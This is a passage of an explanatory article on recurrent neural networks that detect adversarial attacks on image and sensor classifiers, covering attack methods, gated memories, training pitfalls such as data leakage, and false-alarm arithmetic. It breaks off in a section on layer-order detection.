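# Recurrent neural detectors of adversarial inputs to perception classifiers

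## What is a recurrent detector of adversarial inputs asked to decide?

A perception classifier is a neural network that assigns a label to sensor input, such as "stop sign" to a photograph, "pedestrian" to a video frame, or a word to a stretch of sound. Small, deliberate changes to the input, often unnoticeable to a person, can make the classifier give a wrong label. One defence leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network to flag inputs that somebody has tampered with. The second network is a recurrent detector if it reads an ordered series of measurements and carries a memory from each one to the next.

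A car's camera stream is one example of the input a detector must judge. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two published driving networks on a 1,130-metre route in a simulated town, running at 20 time steps a second, and disturbed only the camera images. One attack blurred the picture, as sound waves aimed at a camera's stabiliser can. Another laid coloured strips across it to imitate electromagnetic interference, and a third added faint "ghost" objects. The attacks altered either every frame or only some, down to one in eleven, or about two a second. Altering only some frames was enough to cause catastrophic failures. In the worst case across all the tests, the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic offences, fell by 99%.

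Sahu and colleagues then trained a second network to label each frame as benign or as one of the three attacks, using that frame and the one before it, so that the car could sound an alarm or stop safely. Their detector is a transformer, which compares all its inputs at once, and the networks under attack output steering, throttle and brake commands rather than labels. Otherwise, the problem is the same as for recurrent detectors, in that something other than the driving network has to find a few false frames in a stream.

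### Adversarial and nominal inputs

A classifier is a function $f$ that maps an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers such as pixel values, to one of $k$ labels. A nominal input comes from ordinary operation and has not been changed by an attacker. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) calls such inputs "natural" and counts all of a classifier's training and test data as natural. An adversarial input $x'$ is close to a nominal input $x$ but gets a different, wrong label. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

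*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) lists three measures of how close two inputs are: the number of values that differ ($L_0$), the Euclidean distance ($L_2$), and the largest change to any single value ($L_\infty$). The attacks that matter most for recurrent detectors limit $L_\infty$. This limit is called the perturbation budget and written $\varepsilon$.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why a tiny budget can suffice that needs only a weighted sum. If a unit adds up $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, and the attacker shifts every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by $\varepsilon m n$. For a fixed budget per pixel, the effect therefore grows with the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average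 weight of 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.007$ (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, less than two steps of an 8-bit image), the sum moves by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size would move it much less, because the positive and negative changes mostly cancel out.

A detector's alarm is in effect a claim about intent, but no network can measure intent. It can only detect traces that tend to accompany it. Whether somebody changed an input, whether the classifier mislabelled it and whether it looks unlike the training data are separate facts, and one is often true without the others. Mud on a lens, for example, makes a frame unusual without any attacker. Classifiers also mislabel natural images. The one that Carlini and Wagner used for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, was right on 91.5% of test images, so it mislabelled about one in twelve without any attack.

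In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) call every image their attack methods produce "adversarial", though they note that none of the methods guarantees a misclassification. The stricter definition excludes altered images that the classifier still labels correctly. A detector's score can therefore depend on whether the test set includes failed attacks.

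### FGSM, BIM and PGD

All three attacks adapt the method used to train a network. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss function $J(x, y)$, which measures the network's error and is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input $x$ to increase the loss, using the gradient $\nabla_x J$ to determine whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

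The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

The sign function discards the size of each pixel's gradient and keeps only its direction, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly $\varepsilon$. Computing these changes takes a single backward pass through the network.

Kurakin and colleagues turned this into the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and measures the gradient afresh before each:

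$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_i, y)\big)\big\}$$

The clipping function sets any pixel that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ to the nearest value within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and keeps every pixel between 0 and 255.

If a pixel has the value 120 and the budget is $\varepsilon = 4$, the attack can move it anywhere from 116 to 124. Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of $\alpha = 1$ and set the number of steps to the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$, which is five here. If the gradient at this pixel is +0.03, its sign is +1, so the first step gives 120 + 1 × 1 = 121. This is inside the range, so clipping changes nothing. If the sign stays positive, the pixel reaches 124 on the fourth step. The fifth step would take it to 125, so clipping returns it to 124.

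FGSM would have moved the pixel to 124 in one step, so iterating gains nothing in this case. Iterating helps when the gradient changes along the way. All the other pixels are changing too, so this pixel's gradient may have turned negative by the time it reaches 122. BIM then moves it back to 121, while FGSM, which computes the gradient only once, at the unaltered image, has already moved it to 124.

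Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard opponent:

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_i, y))\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations, and $\Pi$ projects a point outside the set to the nearest point inside it. For an $L_\infty$ budget, that projection is the same clipping as before. According to *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), the practical difference is that PGD starts from a random point within the budget instead of the original image, and may restart from several such points. The pixel in the example might start at 118 or 123.

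Measurements show the benefit of iterating. Kurakin and colleagues attacked the Inception v3 classifier on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. FGSM halved the share of correct top answers even at the smallest budgets, but increasing the budget hardly lowered it further until $\varepsilon$ reached 32, and very large budgets destroyed the picture. BIM made finer changes and produced better adversarial images at every budget below 48. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss under PGD rises steadily and levels off after a small number of steps. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were close together, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

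An iterative attack normally runs all its steps on the attacker's own computer, and the classifier receives only the finished image. A recurrent detector therefore has to get the sequence it reads from somewhere other than the attack's steps.

### A network with a memory

An ordinary feed-forward network turns one input into one output and keeps nothing. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a series $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$ one item at a time and maintains a hidden state $h_t$, a list of numbers that it updates at each step from the new item and its own previous value. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, write the simple version as

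$$h_t = g\,(W x_t + U h_{t-1}), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

where $g$ is a function that squashes its input into a bounded range, such as the hyperbolic tangent. (From here on $x_t$ means whatever signal the detector reads at step $t$, which need not be the image itself.) The matrices $W$ and $U$ hold the learned weights and are the same at every step, so the network can read a series of any length. A detector adds one more layer that turns the last hidden state into a score between 0 and 1, with 1 standing for "adversarial".

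A toy case with a single number as its state shows how the memory works. Let $W = 1$, $U = 0.5$, and let the signal be 0 on ordinary frames and 1 on an altered one. For the series 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, the hidden state is 0, 0, 0.76, 0.36, 0.18. Two frames after the disturbance, the state still holds a trace of it, which a network that saw only the fifth frame could not have. With $U = 0.5$, the trace at least halves at every step, so less than a thousandth of it remains after ten steps.

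The same decay affects training. The correction for an early frame shrinks as it passes back through every later step, so the network learns the influence of recent frames and hardly any of the rest. Chung and colleagues call this the vanishing gradient, and note that gradients can also explode, though rarely. The usual remedy is a gated network. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current signal and the previous state, that multiplies a quantity to control how much of it passes.

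The long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a separate memory cell $c_t$ next to its hidden state. In the version that Chung and colleagues give, with $\sigma$ for the logistic function (which maps any number into the range 0 to 1) and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + V_f c_{t-1})$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + V_i c_{t-1})$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1})$$
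$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + V_o c_t)$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content $\tilde{c}_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory is available to the rest of the network at this step. The fourth line is the important one because it adds to the memory, whereas the simple RNN overwrites it. A forget gate that stays at 0.99 preserves about 90% of a trace over ten steps. One suspicious frame can therefore make the detector more likely to flag later frames, if training has set the forget gate that high.

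The gated recurrent unit (GRU) drops the separate cell and makes do with two gates:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1})$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$
$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh\big(W x_t + U (r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big)$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the past enters the candidate state $\tilde{h}_t$. When it is near 0, the unit behaves as if the current item were the first in the sequence. The update gate $z_t$ mixes the old state with the candidate, so more of one always means less of the other. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares it to a mixing valve for hot and cold water. Unlike an LSTM, a GRU therefore cannot keep all its old memory and add new content at full strength in the same step.

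Textbooks define the update gate in two opposite ways. In the equations above, a large $z_t$ means a large change in the state. In *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the update gate controls how much of the old state is copied into the new one, so a large value means a small change. *Understanding LSTM* (2019) likewise matches the update gate to the LSTM's forget gate and its complement to the input gate. With an old state of 0.8, a candidate of −0.2 and a gate value of 0.1, the new state is 0.70 under the first convention and −0.10 under the second. The choice doesn't affect what the network can learn, but anyone who reads gate values off a trained detector needs to know which convention its code follows.

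Neither gated design, the LSTM or the GRU, is clearly better. Chung and colleagues trained both, along with a simple RNN of matched size, on music and raw speech. All three performed similarly on music. On the two speech datasets, both gated networks beat the simple RNN by a wide margin, with the LSTM best on one and the GRU best on the other. These experiments tested prediction of the next item in a series, so they offer only a hint about detection. Gates should help when the series is long or the informative item comes early, but they may help little in a window of two or three steps.

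### Three kinds of order

A recurrent network needs its input in some order, and detectors for perception classifiers have found three quite different ones.

Video frames in time order are the most natural sequence for a recurrent detector to read. A scene changes little in a twentieth of a second, so what a network computes from consecutive frames should also change smoothly, and an alteration that comes and goes breaks that pattern. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) applies this idea to a simulated drone. BIM alters the depth images the drone uses to steer, and an LSTM reads a signal from inside the steering network over a window of ten time steps. Like the driving networks, the drone's network outputs movement commands rather than labels. An attacker who alters every frame in the same way is harder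 for such a detector to catch than one who alters only a few, because there may be no break between consecutive frames.

Even when the input is a single photograph, a recurrent detector can read a series of outputs from the classifier's successive layers. A deep network is a chain of functions, written $f(x) = f^{(3)}(f^{(2)}(f^{(1)}(x)))$ for three layers, though often there are dozens. The hope is that an adversarial input looks like its true class in the early layers and drifts towards the false one in the later layers. Some classifiers also produce their answer in steps, as a speech recogniser does when it emits one set of probabilities after another, and a detector can read those outputs instead. In both cases the whole series comes from one input, and the detector needs access to the classifier's internal outputs or at least to its full output. Sahu and colleagues designed their detector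 to work alongside a driving network without using its internal outputs.

The last sequence a recurrent detector can examine is the order of queries. An attacker who lacks the classifier's weights cannot compute a gradient, but Aldahdooh and colleagues note that such an attacker can learn by sending inputs and watching the outputs. The steps of this attack leave the attacker's computer and arrive one after another as requests from the same user, so a detector can look for a suspicious history even when each request would pass as harmless. This approach works only if the attacker has to query the classifier. The attackers in the driving study never query the target, because they prepare their changes in advance or on a substitute model, so a detector of query histories would have had no queries to examine.

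Published work uses the word "sequence" for several kinds of order. The kind of order determines what an alarm flags: a moment in a stream, one picture, or a customer's account. It also determines what an attacker would have to change to avoid the alarm. Because of these differences, accuracies from different papers are mostly not comparable.

In work on recurrent detectors, the attacks target a perception classifier, which is usually not recurrent itself, and the recurrent network is used to detect them. A separate literature studies attacks on recurrent networks. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) made an LSTM misclassify film reviews by changing about nine words in seventy-one. In *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019) defended recurrent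 malware classifiers against similar attacks.

### What the attacker knows

Two kinds of knowledge are easy to run together. One concerns the classifier. Aldahdooh and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights, black-box when the attacker has only its inputs and outputs, and gray-box when the attacker knows the training data and builds a substitute from them. The other concerns the detector, and for judging detectors it is the one that counts. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels:

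- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks the classifier alone.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how its makers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. Such an attacker can train a similar detector, defeat that one, and hope that the result carries over.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters as well and can mount an adaptive attack, one designed to fool classifier and detector together.

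An attacker's knowledge of the classifier is independent of its knowledge of the detector. A paper that reports success against "white-box attacks" may mean an attacker who knows every weight of the classifier but doesn't know the detector exists. Carlini and Wagner regard this zero-knowledge setting as the weakest test, which any detector worth considering should pass easily. The driving study uses this setting, because its three attacks target the driving networks and don't take the detector into account.

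### How to count hits and false alarms

The detector outputs a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score becomes an alarm. For a given threshold, the detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs (or windows) that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of nominal ones it flags. Suppose four nominal windows get the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and four adversarial ones get 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9.

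| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots detection rate against false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial window scores higher than a randomly chosen nominal one. In the example, the adversarial window scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.81; random guessing would give 0.5. The equal error rate (EER) is the false alarm rate at the threshold where the false alarm rate equals the share of attacks missed. In the example, it is 25%, at a threshold of 0.50. Some papers report an "EER accuracy", which is one minus the EER.

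An AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. An operator who can tolerate almost no false alarms needs to know the detection rate at the far left of the ROC curve, and in the toy example that operator catches half the attacks, whatever the AUC. A detection rate reported without a false-alarm rate is even less informative. When Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors built as second classifiers on CIFAR-10, they found that catching 70% of the adversarial images meant flagging 40% of the natural ones, and they considered this alone a failure.

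Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, depends on the proportion of attacks in the test set. In most experiments that proportion is far higher than it will be for any camera in service. If one window in a thousand is adversarial, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate.

The effect of a false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per frame, per photograph or per customer. At 20 frames a second, a rate of 1% per frame produces an average of twelve false alarms a minute in a car that is not under attack. With a detector that reads layers, the same rate sends back one clean photograph in a hundred for a second look. With a detector that reads queries, it may lock out one honest customer in a hundred.

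## How is such a detector trained, and when does it raise an alarm?

Researchers usually train a recurrent detector on recordings in which they ran the attack themselves, so they know which frames are adversarial. Hickling and colleagues flew their simulated drone through a training course and generated a nominal and an attacked example at every time step, 15,000 of each. They took the steering network's signal from both sets and split it into the ten-step windows that the LSTM reads.

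The ten steps have to come from one flight, in order. Hickling and colleagues used a store of saved states for an earlier, convolutional detector, but they report that combining such states blindly gives the LSTM poor examples. A window made from unrelated moments contains jumps that no flight produces, and a recurrent network could learn to recognise those jumps.

A recurrent network can also learn to count time steps instead of recognizing attacks. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that predict when a robot arm is about to fail at its task. All 262 failed runs in their data lasted until the time limit of 220 steps, so a score that only counted steps separated failed from successful runs perfectly (AUC 1.000). To prevent this, attacked recordings should be as long as nominal ones, and the attack should begin at a random moment.

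### Windows attacked only in part

Each window needs a label, and a window that straddles the start or end of an attack has no obvious one. Suppose an attack lasts five frames, as in the drone flights, and a ten-frame window moves forward one frame at a time. The usual rules then give very different training sets:

| A window counts as adversarial if | Windows labelled adversarial | Earliest correct alarm |
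|---|---|---|
| any frame is attacked | 14 | 1st attacked frame |
| the last frame is attacked | 5 | 1st attacked frame |
| at least half the frames are attacked | 6 | 5th attacked frame |
| more than half the frames are attacked | 0 | never |

Researchers who look for intruders in computer logs and network traffic face the same choice. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (2026) uses the "any" rule, under which one malicious log entry can cause ten consecutive windows to be labeled malicious. *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?* (Moczkodan and Ragab, 2026) labels each window by its last item, because a live detector has to judge the newest item using the items before it.

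*Fast CRDNN* (2020), which recognises what a construction machine is doing, does not use that rule, because the exact moment of a change is vague and a window whose last sample differs from all the others may confuse the network. It labels each window by majority instead, which delays recognition. If the machine changes activity at the 8th of 15 samples, the network recognises the change only at the 15th. *Cyber Dynamics I* (2026) makes the required share of malicious activity a setting and tests 5%, 25% and 50%. It uses 5% to study how early an alarm can come and 50% as a stricter test.

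The last-frame rule seems the natural choice for a camera that must react to its current view. The "any" rule suits a detector that should keep warning for a while after an attack. The rule also determines what counts as a miss, so two detectors with identical scores can have different detection rates under different rules.

### Training on balanced classes

The usual loss function for such a detector is the binary cross-entropy

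$$L = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

where $p$ is the detector's score and $y$ is 1 for an adversarial window and 0 for a nominal one. An adversarial window with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.3.

A detector can reach a low training loss without learning anything about attacks if very few of its training windows are adversarial. If only one window in 1,000 were adversarial, giving every window a score of 0.001 would produce an average loss of 0.008. With equal numbers of adversarial and nominal windows, the best constant score is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, so the network has to find a real difference between them to improve on it. Whoever generates the attacks can make as many adversarial windows as nominal ones. Moczkodan and Ragab, whose data were 88.5% benign, instead weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency. With two classes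 in that proportion, each nominal window would have a weight of 0.56 and each adversarial one a weight of 4.3.

Balancing the training data changes what the detector's score means. On balanced data, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that the window is adversarial. Where one window in 1,000 is adversarial, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, a probability of less than 1%. Hickling and colleagues treat any score above 0.5 as an attack. This threshold is right only if attacks are as common as ordinary flight and false alarms and missed attacks are equally harmful.

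### Why the split must follow scenes

Developers hold back part of the data to test the detector. If they shuffle all the frames before splitting them, nearly every test frame has a nearly identical frame in the training set, recorded a twentieth of a second earlier or later, and the network can score well by memorizing the training frames. Practitioners questioned for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) describe this mistake. One had pooled the images from all vehicles and split them 70/30 at random.

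*The frame-level leakage trap* (Woo, 2026) measured the effect on a different task, separating an animated film's surface colours from its lighting. For three network designs, splitting by frame rather than by scene raised the test score by 1.6 to 2.0 decibels, which makes the squared error look about a third smaller than it is. With longer training, the gap exceeded 10 decibels. Training on the early frames of each scene and testing on the late ones removed only part of the gap.

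The remedy is to assign whole scenes, drives or flights to one side of the data split. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), on object detection by laser scanner, also counts each recorded sequence as one observation. A 20-second scene with two annotated frames a second therefore counts as one observation rather than forty. Separating whole scenes may still not be enough. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that two widely used driving datasets revisit the same places in their training and test parts, and that the scores of mapping systems fell significantly once researchers split the data by location.

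Overlapping windows share frames, so splitting the data after cutting the windows can also leak frames between the training and test sets. *ST-GAT* (2026) avoids this by using windows that don't overlap, while Moczkodan and Ragab split the data before cutting the windows.

Test data for detectors of adversarial inputs can also leak into training because every attacked frame is an altered copy of a nominal one. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2023) describes an LSTM trained to detect FGSM attacks on a network that estimates a spacecraft's position from camera images. The researchers made 15,000 adversarial samples from only 6,500 images, using five attack strengths, and split the samples 80 to 20 without regard to trajectory. The same image could therefore appear in the training set at one strength and in the test set at another. The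 detector was right on 99.90% of test samples and on 99.21% of frames from three separate trajectories. In a second experiment, with a scale model in a laboratory, it was right on 98.8% of test samples and 96.29% of frames from real camera recordings. The error rate rose about eightfold in the first experiment and threefold in the second. Leakage may not explain all of the increase, since the mix of frames also changed, and in the laboratory so did the camera.

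### Choosing the threshold

The safest way to set the threshold is to use nominal recordings that were left out of training. With 1,000 held-out nominal windows and a target false alarm rate of 5%, the developer puts the threshold just below the 50th-highest score. This method uses no attack examples, so the threshold doesn't depend on which attacks the developer thought of.

The target false alarm rate holds only as long as later data resemble the held-out data. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set their thresholds for false alarms on 5% of successful runs. On new runs, a simple monitor that counts the steps since the arm last made progress had false alarm rates of 7.25% and 7.04% with two different robot networks. A learned monitor that used one network's internal activations averaged 26.5% on tasks that were not in its training data. It still ranked failures above successes well, so its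 AUC did not reveal the increase in false alarms.

### Training on nominal data alone

The supervised detector described so far learns to distinguish nominal windows from the particular attacks in its training set. The alternative is to train a network only on nominal data, either to predict the next item in a series or to compress and reconstruct an input, and to raise the alarm when its error is large. *FortuneTeller* (2019) uses LSTMs and GRUs in this way on readings from a computer's processor. Longer windows were not always better; of twelve lengths between 25 and 300 readings, 100 gave the lowest prediction error for both types of network.

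In *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression*, Cai, Li and Koutsoukos (2020) applied the idea to a simulated car that brakes for a stopped vehicle ahead. (In a cyber-physical system, software controls a physical machine.) The network under attack estimates the distance to that vehicle from a camera image, so it outputs a number, whereas a perception classifier outputs a label. FGSM alters the image to move the estimate towards 100 metres, so the car brakes too late.

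The detector is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a probability distribution over a few numbers and generates new images from that distribution. Cai and colleagues made the compressed code depend on the estimated distance. When an attack makes a near vehicle seem far, the autoencoder generates an image of a far vehicle, which does not match the camera image well.

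For each frame the detector draws $N$ such images and measures the squared error of each. It then compares each error with the errors on a calibration set of nominal images kept out of training. The share of calibration images with an error at least as large is a p-value, so 0.03 means that only 3% of nominal images look as strange. A formula combines the $N$ p-values of the frame into one number:

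$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon\, p_i^{\,\epsilon-1}\, d\epsilon$$

$M$ becomes large only if many of the p-values are small. For ten p-values of 0.5, $\ln M$ is about −1.6; for ten of 0.001, it is about 38. (The $\epsilon$ here is a variable of integration, not the perturbation budget.)

One strange frame is still weak evidence, so the detector keeps a running total, known as a CUSUM (cumulative sum):

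$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log M_{t-1} - \delta)$$

The detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. In one of the settings, $N = 10$, $\delta = 12$ and $\tau = 80$. A nominal frame with $\log M = -1.6$ leaves the total at zero. A frame with $\log M = 38$ adds 26, so four such frames push the total past 80. The detector thus accumulates evidence over time without a recurrent network. It carries a single number, $S_t$, from frame to frame and updates it by a fixed rule, and developers tune only $\delta$ and $\tau$.

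Cai and colleagues ran 100 nominal and 100 attacked episodes with each of six settings, starting each attack at a random step between the 20th and the 60th. They report no false alarms and no misses, with an average delay between 1 and 9 frames. These are good results against a one-step attack that took no account of the detector, but 100 episodes are few. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), on another driving monitor, calculates that zero false alarms in 100 nominal runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 3.6%. The one nominal episode that Cai and colleagues describe in detail lasted seven seconds. If the others were similar, a rate of 3.6% would mean a false alarm every three minutes or so. Cai and colleagues also call the method fast enough for real time, but with $N = 20$ it takes about 76 milliseconds to process a frame, and a new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds.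 With $N = 10$ it takes 38 milliseconds, which is fast enough.

A detector trained only on nominal data isn't tied to known attacks, but it reacts to anything unusual, such as mud on the lens. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates monitors that flag inputs unlike the training data from monitors that flag inputs on which the model behaves abnormally, since either can occur without the other. A supervised detector may ignore mud, but it may also miss an attack that leaves different traces from those it learned.

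### A memory worked by hand

A recurrent detector's state plays the same part as the running total $S_t$, and a one-number version shows when it leads to an alarm. Let

$$h_t = 0.8\,h_{t-1} + 0.2\,s_t$$

where the signal $s_t$ is 0.1 on nominal frames and 0.6 on attacked ones, and let the alarm sound above 0.35. In ordinary operation the state rests at 0.1. When an attack begins, it rises to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20, then to 0.28, 0.344 and 0.395, so the alarm comes at the fourth attacked frame. A single odd frame takes the state to 0.20, after which it sinks back. Even a frame with a signal of 1.0 would take it only to 0.28.

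Because the detector tolerates single odd frames, it can also miss attacks that alter only some frames. If every second frame is attacked, the peaks of the state climb slowly and pass the alarm threshold of 0.35 at the sixth attacked frame. If only every third frame is attacked, the peaks level off at 0.305 and the detector never raises an alarm. The sparsest attack in the driving tests of Sahu and colleagues altered one frame in eleven, which would produce a peak of 0.21 here.

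In the GRU's equations, the 0.2 is an update gate that never changes. Suppose training instead makes the gate open to 0.6 when the signal looks like an attack and close to 0.05 otherwise. The first attacked frame takes the state to 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40, and the alarm sounds at once. Over the next nominal frames the state falls only to 0.385, 0.371 and 0.357, so if one frame in three were attacked, the detector would still be on alert when the next attacked frame arrived.

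The drawback is that a single odd frame now raises an alarm too, unless the gate can distinguish it from an attack. It can't do this with a one-number signal, but it might with a signal of many numbers if an attack disturbs them in a different pattern from a sudden glare and the training recordings contained enough glare. Otherwise, a fixed average or a majority vote over the window may work just as well.

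### The arithmetic of false alarms

At 30 frames a second, a detector that makes one decision per 10-frame window makes three decisions a second, or 10,800 an hour. A 5% false alarm rate would produce 540 false alarms an hour, even though it looks respectable in a results table. Limiting false alarms to one an hour requires a rate below 0.01%. Demonstrating that rate would take between three and four hours of nominal driving without an alarm, and more in practice, because neighbouring windows are not independent.

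The rarity of attacks makes each alarm harder to believe. Take 100,000 windows, of which one in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector that catches 99% of attacks with the same false alarm rate of 5%:

| | Windows | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 100 | 99 |
| Nominal | 99,900 | 4,995 |

Only 99 of 5,094 alarms, about 2%, are real. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one real alarm. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half of all alarms real.

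One adversarial window in 1,000 is a high rate to assume, since it means one every five and a half minutes. At one in a million, about one alarm in 50,000 would be real. But attacks come in bursts, so several alarms in quick succession are better evidence of an attack than these averages suggest, unless false alarms come in bursts too, as they easily could during a stretch of low sun.

### What to measure besides accuracy

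Most results tables count an alarm as a hit even if it comes after the collision. Detection delay, the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm, separates late alarms from timely ones. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which studies faulty sensors, counts only the first alarm, because people act on that one, and treats an alarm before the fault begins as false even if a fault follows. It reports the average delay and the false alarm rate at a fixed rate of missed faults, so that a detector cannot lower its average delay by missing more of the hard cases.

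Reducing the delay before an alarm tends to increase false alarms, a trade-off that *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) also describes for robot monitors. In the toy memory, lowering the threshold from 0.35 to 0.25 moves the alarm from the fourth attacked frame to the second, but a single nominal frame with a signal of 0.9 can then trigger it. Window length also affects the delay. A detector that decides once every ten frames may not receive a window made up entirely of attacked frames until almost twenty frames after the attack began. Cai and colleagues' braking car starts at 90 to 100 kilometres an hour, and at that speed it travels 11 to 13 metres during a nine-frame delay.

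How much delay is acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues studied this for robot arms by returning the simulation to saved moments and trying different responses. They also derived the break-even false alarm rate, above which stopping and restarting is worse than never intervening. Intervening helps only if the time saved on failed runs exceeds the time lost by interrupting successful ones. In their cost model, which counts one reset as equal to ten ordinary runs, even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even with false alarms on only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. The step-counting monitor caught 88% of failures with one of the robot networks, but it caught them late, so its break-even rate was only 1.0%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without it.

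Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for the whole system. Safety Gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, Residual Hazard is the hazard that remains, and Availability Cost is the useful work lost to its alarms. They tested the measures on a simulated car with a pedestrian detector and a monitor that stops the car when the image loses contrast or an object suddenly appears. The monitor looked good when scored frame by frame on catching the pedestrian detector's errors, with a Safety Gain of 0.187, a Residual Hazard of 0.060 and an Availability Cost of 0.065. Over 53 runs of the car, however, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the time the car spent moving by 80%. Much of that loss arises because a stopped car stays stopped for the rest of the run, so a single early false alarm loses most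 of the run's driving time.

A gentler response to the same alarms can reduce the penalty they impose. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had the robot arm pause, retreat and try again instead of resetting, the added penalty fell by a factor of 3 to 13. However, with the two robot networks at full strength, no monitor proved better than leaving the arm alone.

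## Can a recurrent detector judge a single image or recording?

A single photograph has no time order, so a detector that reads sequences has to take one from inside the classifier. Carrara, Becarelli and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial examples detection in features distance spaces*, fed the outputs of the classifier's layers to an LSTM in layer order. The detector caught nearly all the images altered by FGSM and the iterative attacks derived from it, but these attacks made such large changes that the result is weak evidence about subtler ones. Speech suits a recurrent detector better because a speech recogniser already produces a new set of probabilities at every time step.

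### An unusual path through the layers

Carrara and colleagues built their detector on the expectation that an altered image and a real one reach the same label by different paths through the classifier's layers. If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that the classifier labels it "truck", they expected that its layer outputs would start near those of cats and drift toward those of trucks, while a real truck's outputs would stay near those of other trucks throughout.

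They attacked ResNet-50, a classifier with 1,000 classes whose layers form a chain of 16 blocks. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the first block outputs 256 maps of 56 by 56 values, or more than 800,000 numbers. Averaging each map leaves 256 numbers, which record how strongly each feature occurs but not where. The last block has 2,048 maps, so averaging leaves 2,048 numbers.

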